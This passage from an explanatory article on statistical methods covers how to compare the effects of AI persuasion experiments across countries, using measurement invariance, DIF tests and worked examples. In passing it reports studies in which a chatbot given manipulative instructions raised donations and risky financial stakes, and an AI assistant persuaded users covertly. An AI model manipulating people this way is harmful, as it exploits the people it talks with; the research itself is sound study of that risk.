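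This works only if the researcher trusts the right items. The data can show that the third item behaves differently from the other two, but not which are biased. If courtesy had instead added 6 points to the first two items in B and left the third alone, the averages in B would be 56, 56 and 50. The obvious repair would be to free the third item, the only unbiased one, and the analysis would then put B 0.6 standard deviations above A when there was no real difference.

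Alignment is a more automatic repair for surveys with many countries. The researcher starts from the first model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. Software then finds the latent averages and spreads that give the smallest total disagreement between the countries' loadings and intercepts. The total is calculated so that a few large disagreements add less to it than many small ones. With one faulty item, setting B's latent average to 0 leaves a single intercept gap of 6 points, while setting it to 0.2 leaves gaps of 2, 2 and nearly 5. The first solution has the lower total and is the right one in this case.

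As Leitgöb and colleagues explain, alignment assumes that most loadings and intercepts are equal across countries and only a small subset differ. Researchers don't have to choose by hand which items to trust, but the result still depends on the majority of items, so alignment can go wrong in the same way as partial invariance when most items share a bias.

Leitgöb and colleagues also describe other ways to relax the requirement. One method allows every loading and intercept to vary slightly between countries. Another sorts countries into clusters that share the same loadings and intercepts, so a researcher might find that British and American scores are comparable with each other but not with Indian ones. Researchers disagree about whether a failed test should rule out a comparison at all, for example over a survey of trust in scientists in 68 countries.

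### Belief, petition and donation as one scale

All of these methods assume that the items reflect a common cause. In a chatbot experiment, this means that one changed attitude makes a person rate the policy higher, sign the petition and donate. Statisticians call such a construct reflective. Its items should correlate, and leaving one out should make the measurement less precise without changing what it measures.

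A formative construct, by contrast, is made up of its components. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which researchers build from income, education and occupation. Someone who gets a pay rise gains status without becoming better educated. Leaving out income would change what "status" means.

The outcomes of manipulation could be either. A psychologist who wants to know how far a chatbot changed someone's mind would treat ratings, signatures and donations as reflective. A regulator might instead want a tally of harm, which would include the $3 lost by someone who donated without changing their mind. The outcomes in a tally don't need to correlate, so factor analysis can't show whether the tally is comparable between countries. The regulator would have to argue separately that each outcome means the same thing everywhere, and decide on weights, such as whether a lost $3 counts equally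 in India and the United States.

The outcomes may not form one factor. If they all reflected a single attitude and the measures worked the same way everywhere, the country differences should all point the same way, but the Indian results on commitments and beliefs in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues did not. Donations in particular may depend on how much participants need the money. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2017) cites an early survey of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, in which more Indians than Americans relied on the work as a main source of income.

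But country averages can't show whether a single factor underlies the outcomes, because that depends on whether the same people who change their beliefs also sign and donate. The first check would be to correlate the outcomes across participants, separately for each country and experimental condition. Combining the conditions would be misleading, because if the AI raised both ratings and signatures for unrelated reasons, the two would correlate in the combined data even if they were uncorrelated within each condition.

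A full test needs more outcomes per person than these experiments collect. With three outcomes, the data from one country contain six numbers (three variances and three covariances). A one-factor model also has six quantities to estimate (three loadings and three error variances), so it always fits, even if it is wrong. With four outcomes, there are ten numbers and only eight quantities to estimate, so the model can fail to fit.

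Measuring three outcomes is better than measuring two, because two outcomes have only one covariance. If that covariance is lower in one country, researchers can't tell which loading is responsible, or whether attitudes there are more uniform. A third outcome lets them test whether loadings and intercepts match between countries, provided they assume that a single-factor model is correct.

Akbulut and colleagues recorded at most three outcomes per participant, one for belief and two for commitments. All three were yes-or-no, which requires a modified version of the model. Lin and colleagues measured candidate preference with a single question. Asking four or five differently worded questions about the same policy would add perhaps a minute to an experiment and would make at least the attitude scale testable.

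### Tests that researchers have run across countries

*Measurement Invariance of the Resistance to Peer Influence Scale* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to a cross-country test of susceptibility. The researchers gave a self-report questionnaire to 3,771 teenage students in China, Canada and Tanzania. The scale's structure and loadings were equivalent across the three countries and between boys and girls. The intercepts were only partially equivalent, so the researchers compared averages using partial invariance and alignment. Chinese boys reported the most resistance to their peers and Canadian boys the least.

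The questionnaire worked tolerably well in three very different places, which is encouraging. The difference in resistance is harder to interpret because the Canadian students were 12 years old on average, and the Chinese and Tanzanian students about 16. Even with perfect measurement, the difference could reflect age as much as culture. The samples were also unequal, with 2,073 students from China and 642 from Canada, and Chen found that the fit indices are less sensitive when sample sizes are unequal.

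Posch and colleagues had a cleaner result with a questionnaire on why people do small paid tasks online. It covers six kinds of motivation, from enjoyment to having no real reason, and their tests supported comparisons across ten countries. Many chatbot experiments recruit from this sort of workforce, so the result shows that a scale can work across countries in a similar population. But Posch and colleagues first tried two existing scales made for ordinary jobs, then wrote their own items specifically for crowdworkers. No one has developed measures of the outcomes in chatbot experiments this way.

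The survey by Jungherr and colleagues is more recent, and its results are more mixed. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US) to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses were non-lethal, such as analysing satellite images, and three were lethal. The most extreme was a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

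The researchers tested two models. In one, all six items reflected a single factor, support for military AI, while in the other, the lethal and non-lethal items had separate factors. Both models easily passed the metric test. At the scalar step, the one-factor model failed because its CFI fell by 0.015, more than the limit of 0.010. The two-factor model passed narrowly, with a drop of 0.009.

The item averages show why a single factor fits poorly. People in Taiwan supported every use more than people in Finland did, but the gap was 0.36 points for satellite images, 0.70 for suggesting attacks during combat and 0.84 for the fully autonomous system. One overall difference in support can't easily produce such unequal gaps. A two-factor model allows the countries to differ more on lethal uses than on non-lethal ones.

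This suggests that the failure reflects a difference in opinion between countries, specifically about AI that kills, more than a fault in the questions. The same could happen with manipulation. If Indians differed from Britons in their willingness to act but not in their beliefs, a one-factor model would fail the scalar test, and two separate scores would describe the difference better than one.

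The two-factor model calls for some caution, though, because its factors correlate at 0.96, so people who support one kind of use nearly always support the other. Some of its better performance is also automatic, because it gives each country two latent averages instead of one, which leaves 32 restrictions at the scalar step, compared with 40 in the one-factor model. Jungherr and colleagues treat the country averages as approximate and base their main conclusions on associations within countries, which require only equal loadings.

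The tests also leave out people who gave no ratings. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. The French average therefore describes a more selective group, those who felt able to judge, and tests of loadings and intercepts would not reveal this. People who abandon a conversation with a chatbot partway through could cause a similar problem.

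### What is known about the susceptibility scales

For the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, the best evidence comes from comparing groups within one country. Tang and colleagues tested the 30-item version on 1,287 Canadians. They worried that older people might answer the need for cognition items, which ask whether people enjoy hard thinking, according to how well they can still do it. A difference between age groups would then be weak evidence of how much each group enjoys thinking.

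The scale passed at all three levels for age and for gender. The changes in CFI were smaller than in the military survey:

| Scale and groups compared | CFI of first model | CFI lost with equal loadings | CFI lost with equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, one factor, nine countries | 0.982 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| Military AI, two factors, nine countries | 0.987 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Persuasion scale, three age groups | 0.969 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
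| Persuasion scale, men and women | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

However, the pass depends on which rule is used. All four losses in the last column exceed the limit of 0.002 that Meade and colleagues favoured, and chi-square tests also rejected equal intercepts for both age and gender. Still, a loss of 0.003 is small and seems unlikely to explain the larger differences that Tang and colleagues reported. For example, on social influence, scored from 3 to 21 across three items, people under 35 averaged 9.9 and people over 54 averaged 6.9.

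None of this bears directly on comparisons between countries. The original check of the short version pooled 278 Americans and Indians into one sample, so it had the same limitation as the full scale. Tang and colleagues excluded from their analysis 205 Canadians who had completed the scale in French. Comparing them with the English speakers would have been a small but useful test of whether the scale works the same way in both languages within a single country.

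The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST) measures how well people judge news when no one is trying to persuade them. In its standard version, people see 20 headlines, ten real and ten fake, and mark each as real or fake. Their score is the number they get right. Maertens, Götz and colleagues developed the test in the United States and then gave it to further samples there and in Britain (*The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, 2023).

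They fitted the same model separately to an American and a British sample from one recruitment company. The fit was nearly identical, with a CFI of 0.90 in the American sample and 0.91 in the British one, and an RMSEA of 0.041 in both. They concluded that the test works similarly in the two countries, but similar fit in separate samples supports only the configural level. The model could still fit both samples if a headline had a loading of 10 in one country and 7 in the other, as in the worked example.

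Maertens and colleagues also point out that scores were similar in the two countries. The median American got 14 headlines right and the median Briton 13. This is weak evidence too, because if a test is harder for one group, the two groups may get similar scores despite a real difference in ability. Some of the headlines are easier for Americans, such as "Republicans Divided in Views of Trump's Conduct, Democrats Are Broadly Critical". A Briton who is just as good at judging news but pays less attention to Congress might well get that one wrong.

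Fit also varied more between recruitment platforms than between countries. The second British sample, from Prolific, had a CFI of 0.86. Researchers who recruited through one platform in Britain and another in India could therefore mistake a difference between platforms for a difference between countries.

Maertens and colleagues tested whether the loadings of a separate 16-item version differed by sex, age or education, and found no significant difference for any item. They used their first American sample of 409 people, which is small for finding differences in individual loadings, and they did not test the equivalent of intercepts.

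Researchers have since given the test to more than 66,000 people in 24 countries, according to the University of British Columbia, where some of the researchers work. In that 2025 study, the youngest adults, conservatives, and people with less education did worse at telling real headlines from fake ones. Comparing these groups requires weaker assumptions than ranking countries, but it still assumes that the test works the same way for each group. *Profiling the susceptibility to misinformation* (Ernst, 2025) reports the researchers' caution that the test was available only in English, so participants mostly came from English-speaking countries or had good English. For anyone answering in a second language, a low score may reflect trouble understanding the headlines as well as trouble judging them.

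## Testing single yes-or-no outcomes for country bias

Factor analysis tests a set of items together. To test a single outcome, such as whether a person donated, researchers can check for differential item functioning (DIF), which means that the outcome differs between countries among people who hold the same attitude.

A difference in overall rates does not by itself show DIF. Suppose that in both country A and country B, 30% of a policy's lukewarm supporters and 60% of its strong supporters donate to a campaign for it. If strong supporters make up 50% of participants in A and 80% in B, and the rest are lukewarm, then 45% of participants donate in A and 54% in B. The donation measure works identically in both countries, and the nine-point gap comes entirely from a difference in opinion. Psychometricians call this kind of real difference "impact".

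### Matching people before comparing them

A common test for differential item functioning (DIF) is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which began in biostatistics and later became standard for checking exam questions. The researcher sorts people into levels by their score on related items, compares the odds of the outcome between countries within each level, and combines these comparisons into one odds ratio.

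Here is an example with 100 people from each country at each level, where a low or high score means weaker or stronger support for the policy:

| Matched level | Donated in A | Donated in B | Odds in A | Odds in B | Odds ratio (B to A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 45 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 1.91 |
| High | 60 | 75 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

To combine the levels, the researcher multiplies the donors in B by the non-donors in A at each level, divides by the number of people at that level (200), and adds up the results. The same sum for non-donors in B and donors in A goes underneath:

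(45 × 70 ÷ 200 + 75 × 40 ÷ 200) ÷ (55 × 30 ÷ 200 + 25 × 60 ÷ 200) = 30.75 ÷ 15.75 = 1.95

So among people with the same matching score, the odds of donating are about twice as high in B.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that develops standardised exams, converts this ratio to a scale on which zero means no DIF:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(*α*)

Here *α* is the combined odds ratio with the reference group's odds in the numerator. If A is the reference group, *α* is 1 ÷ 1.95 = 0.51 and Δ is +1.57. The plus sign means the item favours B. Ignoring the sign, a Δ below 1 counts as negligible, from 1 to 1.5 as moderate, and 1.5 or more as large. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) converts the two boundaries into odds ratios of 1.53 and 1.89. If half the people at some level donate in one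 country, the DIF counts as moderate when about 40% of people at that level donate in the other, and as large when about 35% or fewer do.

The DIF in the example is big enough to count as large, but the full ETS rule also requires Δ to be significantly greater than 1 (Henninger, Debelak and Strobl, 2022, *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*). With 100 people per cell, the standard error of Δ is about 0.5, so the example's Δ of 1.57 is not significantly greater than 1 and the item is classed as moderate. The same percentages would count as large with about 210 people per cell. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for the large class often misses DIF even in big samples.

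### When the gap depends on the attitude

Logistic regression does the same job with an equation:

log odds of donating = *β*₀ + *β*₁*θ* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃*θG*

Here *θ* is the matching score, and *G* is 0 for country A and 1 for country B. If only *β*₂ differs from zero, the gap in log odds between the countries is the same at every level of the attitude. This is uniform DIF, equivalent to a difference in intercepts. If *β*₃ differs from zero, the gap grows, shrinks or reverses as the attitude changes. This is non-uniform DIF, equivalent to a difference in loadings.

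In the example, coding the low level as 0 and the high level as 1 gives *β*₂ = 0.65 and *β*₃ = 0.05, so the DIF is almost entirely uniform.

Suppose instead that 45% of people in B donate at both levels, which is more than in A at the low level and less than in A at the high level. The Mantel–Haenszel ratio is then (45 × 70 + 45 × 40) ÷ (55 × 30 + 55 × 60), which is exactly 1, so the procedure detects no bias. But *β*₃ in the regression is −1.25. For a study of manipulation, this fault would be worse than the first, because whether people in B donate would be unrelated to what they think.

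For logistic regression, *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* recommends at least 200 people per group, and advises researchers to consider the size of the DIF as well as its statistical significance. Researchers agree less on how to judge that size. One measure is the rise in pseudo-*R*², roughly how much better the model predicts answers when it includes country. Cichrová and colleagues describe one set of cut-offs under which a rise of 0.10 is negligible, and a later set under which it is large.

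### The items that do the matching

Both methods rely on a matching score that means the same thing in each country. The items that make up that score are called anchors, and checking them for DIF requires other anchors.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show what happens when a researcher picks the wrong anchor item. In their five-item example, the first three items are equally easy in both groups for people with the same trait level, while the fourth is easier for the second group by 0.6 in log odds and the fifth by 0.8. A researcher who uses the fifth item as the anchor will conclude that the first three are 0.8 harder for the second group and the fourth is 0.2 harder, and will overestimate the second group's average trait level by 0.8. The two accounts predict the same answers, so no amount of data can show which is correct.

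One option, similar to alignment, is to choose the explanation with the least total DIF. This amounts to treating the median item as unbiased, which gives the right answer here because three of the five items are unbiased. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that several other methods also implicitly assume that many items are free of DIF.

A chatbot experiment with three outcomes per person offers little basis for that assumption. Suppose the belief measure is sound, but people in country B sign petitions more readily (by 0.6) and donate more readily (by 0.8) than equally convinced people in A. The median is now 0.6. The method would find no bias in the petition outcome, wrongly flag the belief measure as biased against B, and lead researchers to conclude that people in B were more convinced. With only two outcomes, there is no majority to rely on. The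 mismatch between commitments and beliefs among Indian participants in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues could fit either account.

To reduce bias in the matching score, researchers often drop the items that show DIF and run the test again. Zwick found that this helps when the bias mostly runs in one direction, but can make detection worse when biases in opposite directions cancel out. A study that drops one of three outcomes also has only two left to match on.

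Longer scales do not always avoid the problem either. *The equivalence of measures on the Connectedness to Nature Scale* compared two language versions of a 13-item questionnaire and flagged more than half the items for possible bias. When so many items are flagged, the median item may itself be biased.

The same problem comes up in tests of AI models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applied DIF methods to safety tests in several languages, with models in place of human respondents. To address the circularity, the researchers compared their method of choosing anchors with logistic regression and Mantel–Haenszel. The methods' item rankings were only somewhat similar, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.24. Both checks also matched models on total score, which included the suspect items.

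### What a study would have to add

The data that Akbulut and colleagues collected would support a rough test. They recorded each person's final rating from 0 to 100, so they could compare how often people with similar ratings signed the petition in each country. Using the rating as the anchor would assume that a 70 means the same thing in each country. The Indian participants also rated different policies from everyone else. The British and American experiments shared one policy, whether police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public, with nearly the same petition text. With three policies assigned at random in each country, about 400 Britons and 450 Americans would have received it. That is enough people overall, but splitting them between the two versions of the AI and the control group leaves only about 140 per group in each country.

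The extra attitude questions that factor analysis requires would also give a better matching score, especially if researchers included six to ten of them and checked them for DIF first. *Validity of a single-item indicator of treatment side effect bother* used a similar method to test whether cancer patients in different countries answered one question about side effects in the same way. The researchers divided patients into five levels by their total score on a longer questionnaire, split the answers to the question into two categories, and ran the Mantel–Haenszel test for each pair of countries.

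It would be best to run the test separately for people who talked to the AI and people who didn't, as with the correlations between outcomes. An outcome can work the same way in two countries before a conversation and still respond differently to the AI.

### From flagged items to wrong conclusions

A study of physical function shows how much DIF can matter in practice. In *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function*, Plessen, Fischer and colleagues (2024) tested 35 questions about demanding tasks, such as climbing the stairs of a ten-storey building without stopping, on 1,600 people in the United States, 1,000 in Germany and 1,001 in Argentina.

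There is no agreed way to decide which items have DIF, so they ran the analysis in 272 ways, varying the countries compared, the adjustment for age, the source of the item parameters and the rule for flagging an item. The number of flagged items ranged from none to all 35. Every analysis that flagged more than ten items used likelihood ratio tests, which look for statistical significance.

Plessen and colleagues set those tests aside because they were too sensitive. In the remaining 176 analyses, 22 items were never flagged, and four were flagged more than 10% of the time:

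| Task | Share of analyses that flagged it |
|---|---|
| Pulling two children on a sled or wagon | 60.2% |
| Walking across a balance beam | 52.8% |
| Passing a 20-pound turkey or ham at the table | 34.1% |
| Swimming laps for 30 minutes | 10.2% |

The researchers suggest that experience explains these results. For instance, Americans who celebrate Thanksgiving have more practice at passing a turkey. This explanation seems plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

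The researchers then recalculated everyone's score, letting the four items work differently in each country. The scores have an average of 50 in the general population and a standard deviation of 10. The correction changed them by an average of 0.16 points, and 95% of the changes were between −1.50 and 1.18 points. After the correction, Argentines still scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than Americans, but the Argentines were also about nine years younger on average.

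This result is reassuring for a 35-item questionnaire, but the analysis assumes that all the items measure a single trait, and the one-factor model fitted poorly in Argentina (CFI = 0.74) and Germany (CFI = 0.76). Plessen and colleagues also warn that in a short version of the questionnaire, DIF in a single item could substantially skew the results. An experiment that records one donation per person has no other items to dilute the bias, so any bias in that outcome fully affects the comparison between countries.

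Significance tests for DIF, like the chi-square test of fit, depend heavily on sample size. In simulations by Henninger and colleagues, a test for differences between groups detected DIF just too small to count as moderate 18% of the time in the smallest samples and 98% of the time in the largest.

But the ETS size classes are not a safe guide for manipulation research either. Their "negligible" class includes odds ratios up to 1.53, and in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, all twelve odds ratios for the AI's effect on commitments, free or monetary, were below that. A bias that an exam board could ignore might therefore be larger than the effect being measured. In the policy experiments, 14.7% of people donated after talking to the AI that had been given manipulative instructions, compared with 12.1% of those who read the cards, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. The gap between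 countries in the worked example was 15 points.

### Money, charities and petitions

Even a convincing finding of DIF would not explain why people with the same attitude act differently. Several possible reasons for differences in donations and signatures are unrelated to how easily an AI can manipulate someone.

The bonus was not worth the same in each country. Americans in the policy experiments could donate a $3 bonus, which became £3 in the UK and ₹180 in India. The Indian bonus was the smallest at market exchange rates, but its size relative to participants' usual earnings matters more. If ₹180 represents more working time for an Indian crowdworker than $3 does for an American one, Indians give up more when they donate. That should make them donate less often, yet they donated more often, so the value of the bonus may have made the difference between the countries look smaller rather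 than caused it.

The offer itself can also differ between countries. In the finance experiments, British and American participants read in their instructions that they could lose half of the extra bonus they staked, while Indian participants read that they could lose "part or all" of it. The payout table shown to everyone listed the loss as half. A cautious Indian participant who believed the instructions would have had more reason to keep the money than an equally cautious American.

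Donating also requires some trust in the recipient. The organisations were fictitious, so Akbulut and colleagues told participants not to leave the browser window, which kept them from looking the groups up. Participants had to decide based on a short description of an unfamiliar advocacy group, and someone from a country where fake charities are a familiar problem might well refuse even if the AI had convinced them. Another person might distrust lobbying groups in particular but give readily to a hospital.

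Signing a petition is free, but people differ in how often they have done it and in what they expect to happen afterward. Someone who has never signed one may hesitate over a signature that would mean little to someone who signs online petitions every month, or may worry about having their name on a political document. The petitions were anonymous, which should reduce that worry for participants who believed they were.

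The published survey questions are not enough to separate these explanations. Akbulut and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI and skill in using it, and, depending on the domain, about financial knowledge, willingness to take financial risks or interest in health. They did not ask about income, trust in charities or past petitions, though these questions would be easy to add. It would also be easy to offer everyone a second petition and a second charity unrelated to the conversation. Responses to these would show how readily people in each country sign and give when no AI has argued for it.

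## Comparing the effect of an AI between countries

Many of the biases that make countries hard to compare affect the control group too. If people in one country sign petitions readily or rate everything highly, they do so whether or not they have talked to an AI. Researchers can remove some of this bias by first measuring the difference between the AI group and the control group within each country, then comparing those differences across countries.

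### What subtracting the control group removes

Under the standard measurement model, the average rating in each group is:

AI group: *ν* + *λ* × (average attitude with the AI)

Control group: *ν* + *λ* × (average attitude without it)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *λτ*, where *τ* (tau) is the average shift in attitude that the AI caused. The intercept *ν* cancels because it is the same in both groups. Researchers therefore need equal loadings, but not equal intercepts, to compare effects on a rating scale, just as a rise in temperature is the same number of degrees in Kelvin and Celsius.

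In the worked example, the expected rating was 50 + 10*η* in country A and 56 + 7*η* in country B. Suppose a chatbot shifts attitudes by 0.8 in both. If attitudes start at an average of 0, the average rating rises from 50 to 58 in A and from 56 to 61.6 in B, so the measured effects are 8 points and 5.6 points. Taking the difference in ratings within each country removes the six-point gap in intercepts, but the chatbot still looks over 40% more effective in A.

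In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, policy conversations moved ratings by about 3.8 points in the United States and 10 in Canada. For unequal loadings alone to produce that gap, one unit of attitude would have to move the rating 2.6 times as far in Canada. That seems too large a difference to come from how people use a scale, unless many Americans had already rated their candidate at 0 or 100 and could not go any further.

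Researchers often try to make effects comparable by dividing them by the standard deviation of the answers. This would work in the example, where 8 ÷ 10 and 5.6 ÷ 7 are both 0.8, but only because the example has no random error and attitudes vary equally in both countries. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, warn that standardising can make identical effects look different. Suppose the scale follows 50 + 10*η* in both countries, but people in B answer more carelessly, so random error has a standard deviation of 15 there and 5 in A. The effect is 8 points in both countries, but the standardised effect is 0.72 in A and 0.44 in B. Gilbert, in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, found the same kind of shrinkage when researchers add items into a score and then standardise the effect on that score.

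### Yes-or-no outcomes

Subtraction removes the intercept because the rating rises in a straight line with the attitude. The chance of signing a petition does not. Suppose people sign when their support for a policy passes some threshold, and support follows a normal distribution. The threshold does the job of the intercept, and it is lower in a country where people sign readily. The table shows what happens when an AI raises everyone's support by 0.3 standard deviations:

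| Sign without the AI | Sign after talking to the AI | Rise in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.3% | 6.3 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 61.8% | 11.8 | 1.62 |
| 90% | 94.3% | 4.3 | 1.84 |

The AI has the same effect on support in every row. But it looks nearly twice as effective in the 50% country as in the 10% country when the effect is measured in percentage points, and slightly more effective in the 10% country when it is measured by the odds ratio.

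The odds ratio is the safer of the two here. If support followed a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, the odds ratio would be the same in every row, and the intercept would drop out again. But the two distributions have similar shapes, and a single yes-or-no answer from each person isn't enough to tell which one is right.

Results from Akbulut and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. Compared with the flip cards, the AI with manipulative instructions raised donations in the policy experiments by 2.6 percentage points, from 12.1%. In the finance experiments, it raised the share of people who staked their bonus by 10.3 points, from 52.1%. The finance effect is about four times as large in percentage points, but only about twice as large under the normal model, where the shifts are 0.12 and 0.26 standard deviations. The same distortion would affect a comparison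 between countries with different habits of giving. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) uses linear probability models for its yes-or-no outcomes, which give effects in percentage points. These are easy to interpret within one population, but of the available measures they depend most on how many people would have acted anyway.

Turning a rating into a yes-or-no outcome brings the intercept back in the same way. Take the rule that a strengthened belief must move at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Suppose two people with the same attitude live in different countries, and courtesy adds 6 points to every rating in the second. The AI moves both of them by 8 points:

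| | Starting rating | Rating needed | Final rating | Strengthened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No courtesy | 80 | 90 | 88 | No |
| Courtesy adds 6 | 86 | 93 | 94 | Yes |

Belief flips have the same problem, because courtesy changes how far a rating is from the midpoint. Subtracting the control group's result can't remove this bias, since flips are counted for each person before the results are averaged. The bias reverses when the AI argues against the policy. Akbulut and colleagues assigned the direction at random, so some of the bias would cancel, but how much depends on how opinion is spread along the scale in each country.

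The simplest remedy is to analyse the original ratings. When the outcome is an action, Fu and Green recommend adding up several yes-or-no items. In their simulations of totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 items, the relationship between the total and the latent variable became more linear as the number of items grew. This works less well when the items share the same errors, so asking people to sign ten near-identical petitions would be little better than asking them to sign one.

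### Checking loadings with the treatment itself

An experiment also offers a new way to test whether loadings are equal. The test relies on the latent treatment effect, a term used in *Causal Inference with Latent Outcomes* (Stoetzer, Zhou and Steenbergen, 2024). For one person, this is the difference between the attitude they would have after talking to the AI and the attitude they would have otherwise. Experiments estimate its average across people, *τ*.

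Fu and Green assume that the treatment changes people's answers only by changing the latent variable, and leaves the measurement error alone. The effect on one outcome is then *λ*₁*τ* and the effect on another is *λ*₂*τ*. Dividing one by the other gives

*λ*₂*τ* ÷ *λ*₁*τ* = *λ*₂ ÷ *λ*₁

The size of the AI's effect cancels as long as it isn't zero, leaving the relative loading, which is how sensitive one outcome is compared with the other.

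They tried this on a field experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2020, in which canvassers talked to people at home about immigration. One outcome combined five questions about undocumented immigrants, and the other combined three about immigration policy. After adjusting for earlier attitudes, a full conversation, in which both sides exchanged personal stories, raised the first score by 0.418 and the second by 0.689. A shortened version raised them by 0.088 and 0.143. The second increase is about 1.6 times the first for both versions, and the ratios should match if both conversations worked by changing a single attitude. But the effects of the shortened version were too small to distinguish from zero, so the close match is partly luck.

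To test comparability between countries, researchers would calculate this ratio separately in each one. Suppose the chatbot experiment in A and B also has a score for how many campaign actions people agree to take, and this score follows 20 + 4*η* in both countries:

| | Effect on rating | Effect on action score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| Country B | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.57 |

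The unequal ratios show that at least one loading differs between the countries. The test does not require the AI to be equally effective in both. If the AI shifted attitudes by only 0.4 in B, the effects there would be 2.8 and 1.6, and the ratio would still be 0.57.

However, the ratio can't show which outcome has the measurement fault, and it doesn't change when a fault affects both equally. If the action score's loading in B were also 70% of its loading in A, the effects in B would be 5.6 and 2.24, and the ratio would be 0.40 in both countries. The AI would still look less effective in B than it was.

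The test also needs a lot of data. If each effect in the table has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, the standard error of the 0.17 difference between the ratios is about 0.25. Detecting a difference that size four times out of five would take about 16 times as many participants. Ratios between small effects, such as those on donations, would be even less precise.

In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) prove a more general version of the result. If a treatment works only through one latent variable, its effect on each outcome, divided by that outcome's loading, must be the same. So if a treatment changes one outcome but not another, it can't be working only through that variable, even if the outcomes fit a one-factor model well. They also derive a similar test for what a scale predicts,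 and use it to compare answers to the Satisfaction with Life Scale with later deaths. They find strong evidence against a single underlying "life satisfaction" that accounts for the whole relationship between the answers and mortality.

The finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues come close to such a case. The AI with manipulative instructions multiplied the odds of a strengthened belief by 4.76 but the odds of asking for financial advice by only 1.20 (95% interval 0.96 to 1.49). A single attitude could still underlie both outcomes, because the interval allows for a small effect and the advice outcome may have a low loading. But someone who knew only one of these effects could not infer the other.

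*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* has a design better suited to the question. It tests eight conversational strategies on six outcomes, including both attitudes and actions. If a single attitude lay behind all six, the ratio of the effects on any two outcomes should be roughly constant across the strategies. Repeating the experiment in several countries would show whether that ratio is also constant across countries.

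Measuring extra outcomes can also be a better use of money than recruiting extra people. Fu and Green give the example of a researcher with 500 participants, one outcome and $5,000 left to spend, where another outcome costs $1,000 and another participant costs $10. The researcher would get the most precise estimate by adding one outcome and 400 people if the outcomes are fairly reliable, or two outcomes and 300 people if they are less reliable.

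### When the conversation changes how people answer

All of this assumes that the AI affects answers only by changing attitudes. Demand effects, in which participants work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, violate that assumption. Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for a policy may rate the policy higher out of politeness, without having changed their mind. Such politeness raises ratings in the AI group but not in a control group that chatted about something neutral, so subtracting the control group's ratings doesn't remove its effect.

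Suppose the rating and the action score have loadings of 10 and 4 in both countries. The AI shifts attitudes by 0.8 in A and by 0.5 in B, but politeness adds 3 points to the AI group's ratings in B. The effect on the rating is then 8 points in both countries, which hides the smaller shift in attitudes in B. The effect on the action score is 3.2 in A and 2.0 in B, so the ratio of the action effect to the rating effect is 0.40 in A and 0.25 in B. A researcher would notice that something was wrong but could easily conclude that the loadings differed. If politeness raised both outcomes in proportion, the ratio would not change. Demand effects would matter less if they were equally strong everywhere, but norms of courtesy give some reason to expect that they are not.

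The size of demand effects in chatbot experiments is hard to estimate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares two ways of arguing with people about universal basic income. In the stealth treatment, an AI assistant brought the topic into ordinary conversations when it had the opportunity. In the other treatment, 1,406 people each had a single open conversation with an AI inside a survey, the usual method in this field. The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times as much as the stealth treatment. Demand effects could account for some of the gap, since people can easily guess the purpose of a persuasive chat inside a survey. But the open conversation also kept to one subject, which alone may explain a much larger effect.

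Researchers can make the study's purpose harder to guess. In the canvassing experiment, participants filled in a series of surveys that had no visible connection to the canvasser's visit. A chatbot experiment could ask for people's opinions a week later, in what looks like an unrelated survey. Some of the real effect might have faded by then, though.

Fu and Green also describe a direct test of whether the outcomes have the same loadings and error variances in the treatment and control groups. In the canvassing data, the test gave a p-value of 0.171, which they read as some cause for concern but not decisive. *Causal Parameter Moderation* (2026) makes the broader point that a treatment can change the parameters of individual items as well as the average of the latent variable. A multi-country study would need to run this test in every country, because the measure might work identically in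 every country's control group and still differ among people who had talked to the AI. However, the test would miss a constant bonus for politeness that raised every outcome in proportion to its loading.

### Effects that differ from item to item

A treatment can also affect some items more than others. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 24 trials of a common class of antidepressants, in which doctors had rated 5,313 patients on 17 symptoms, including low mood, guilt and insomnia.

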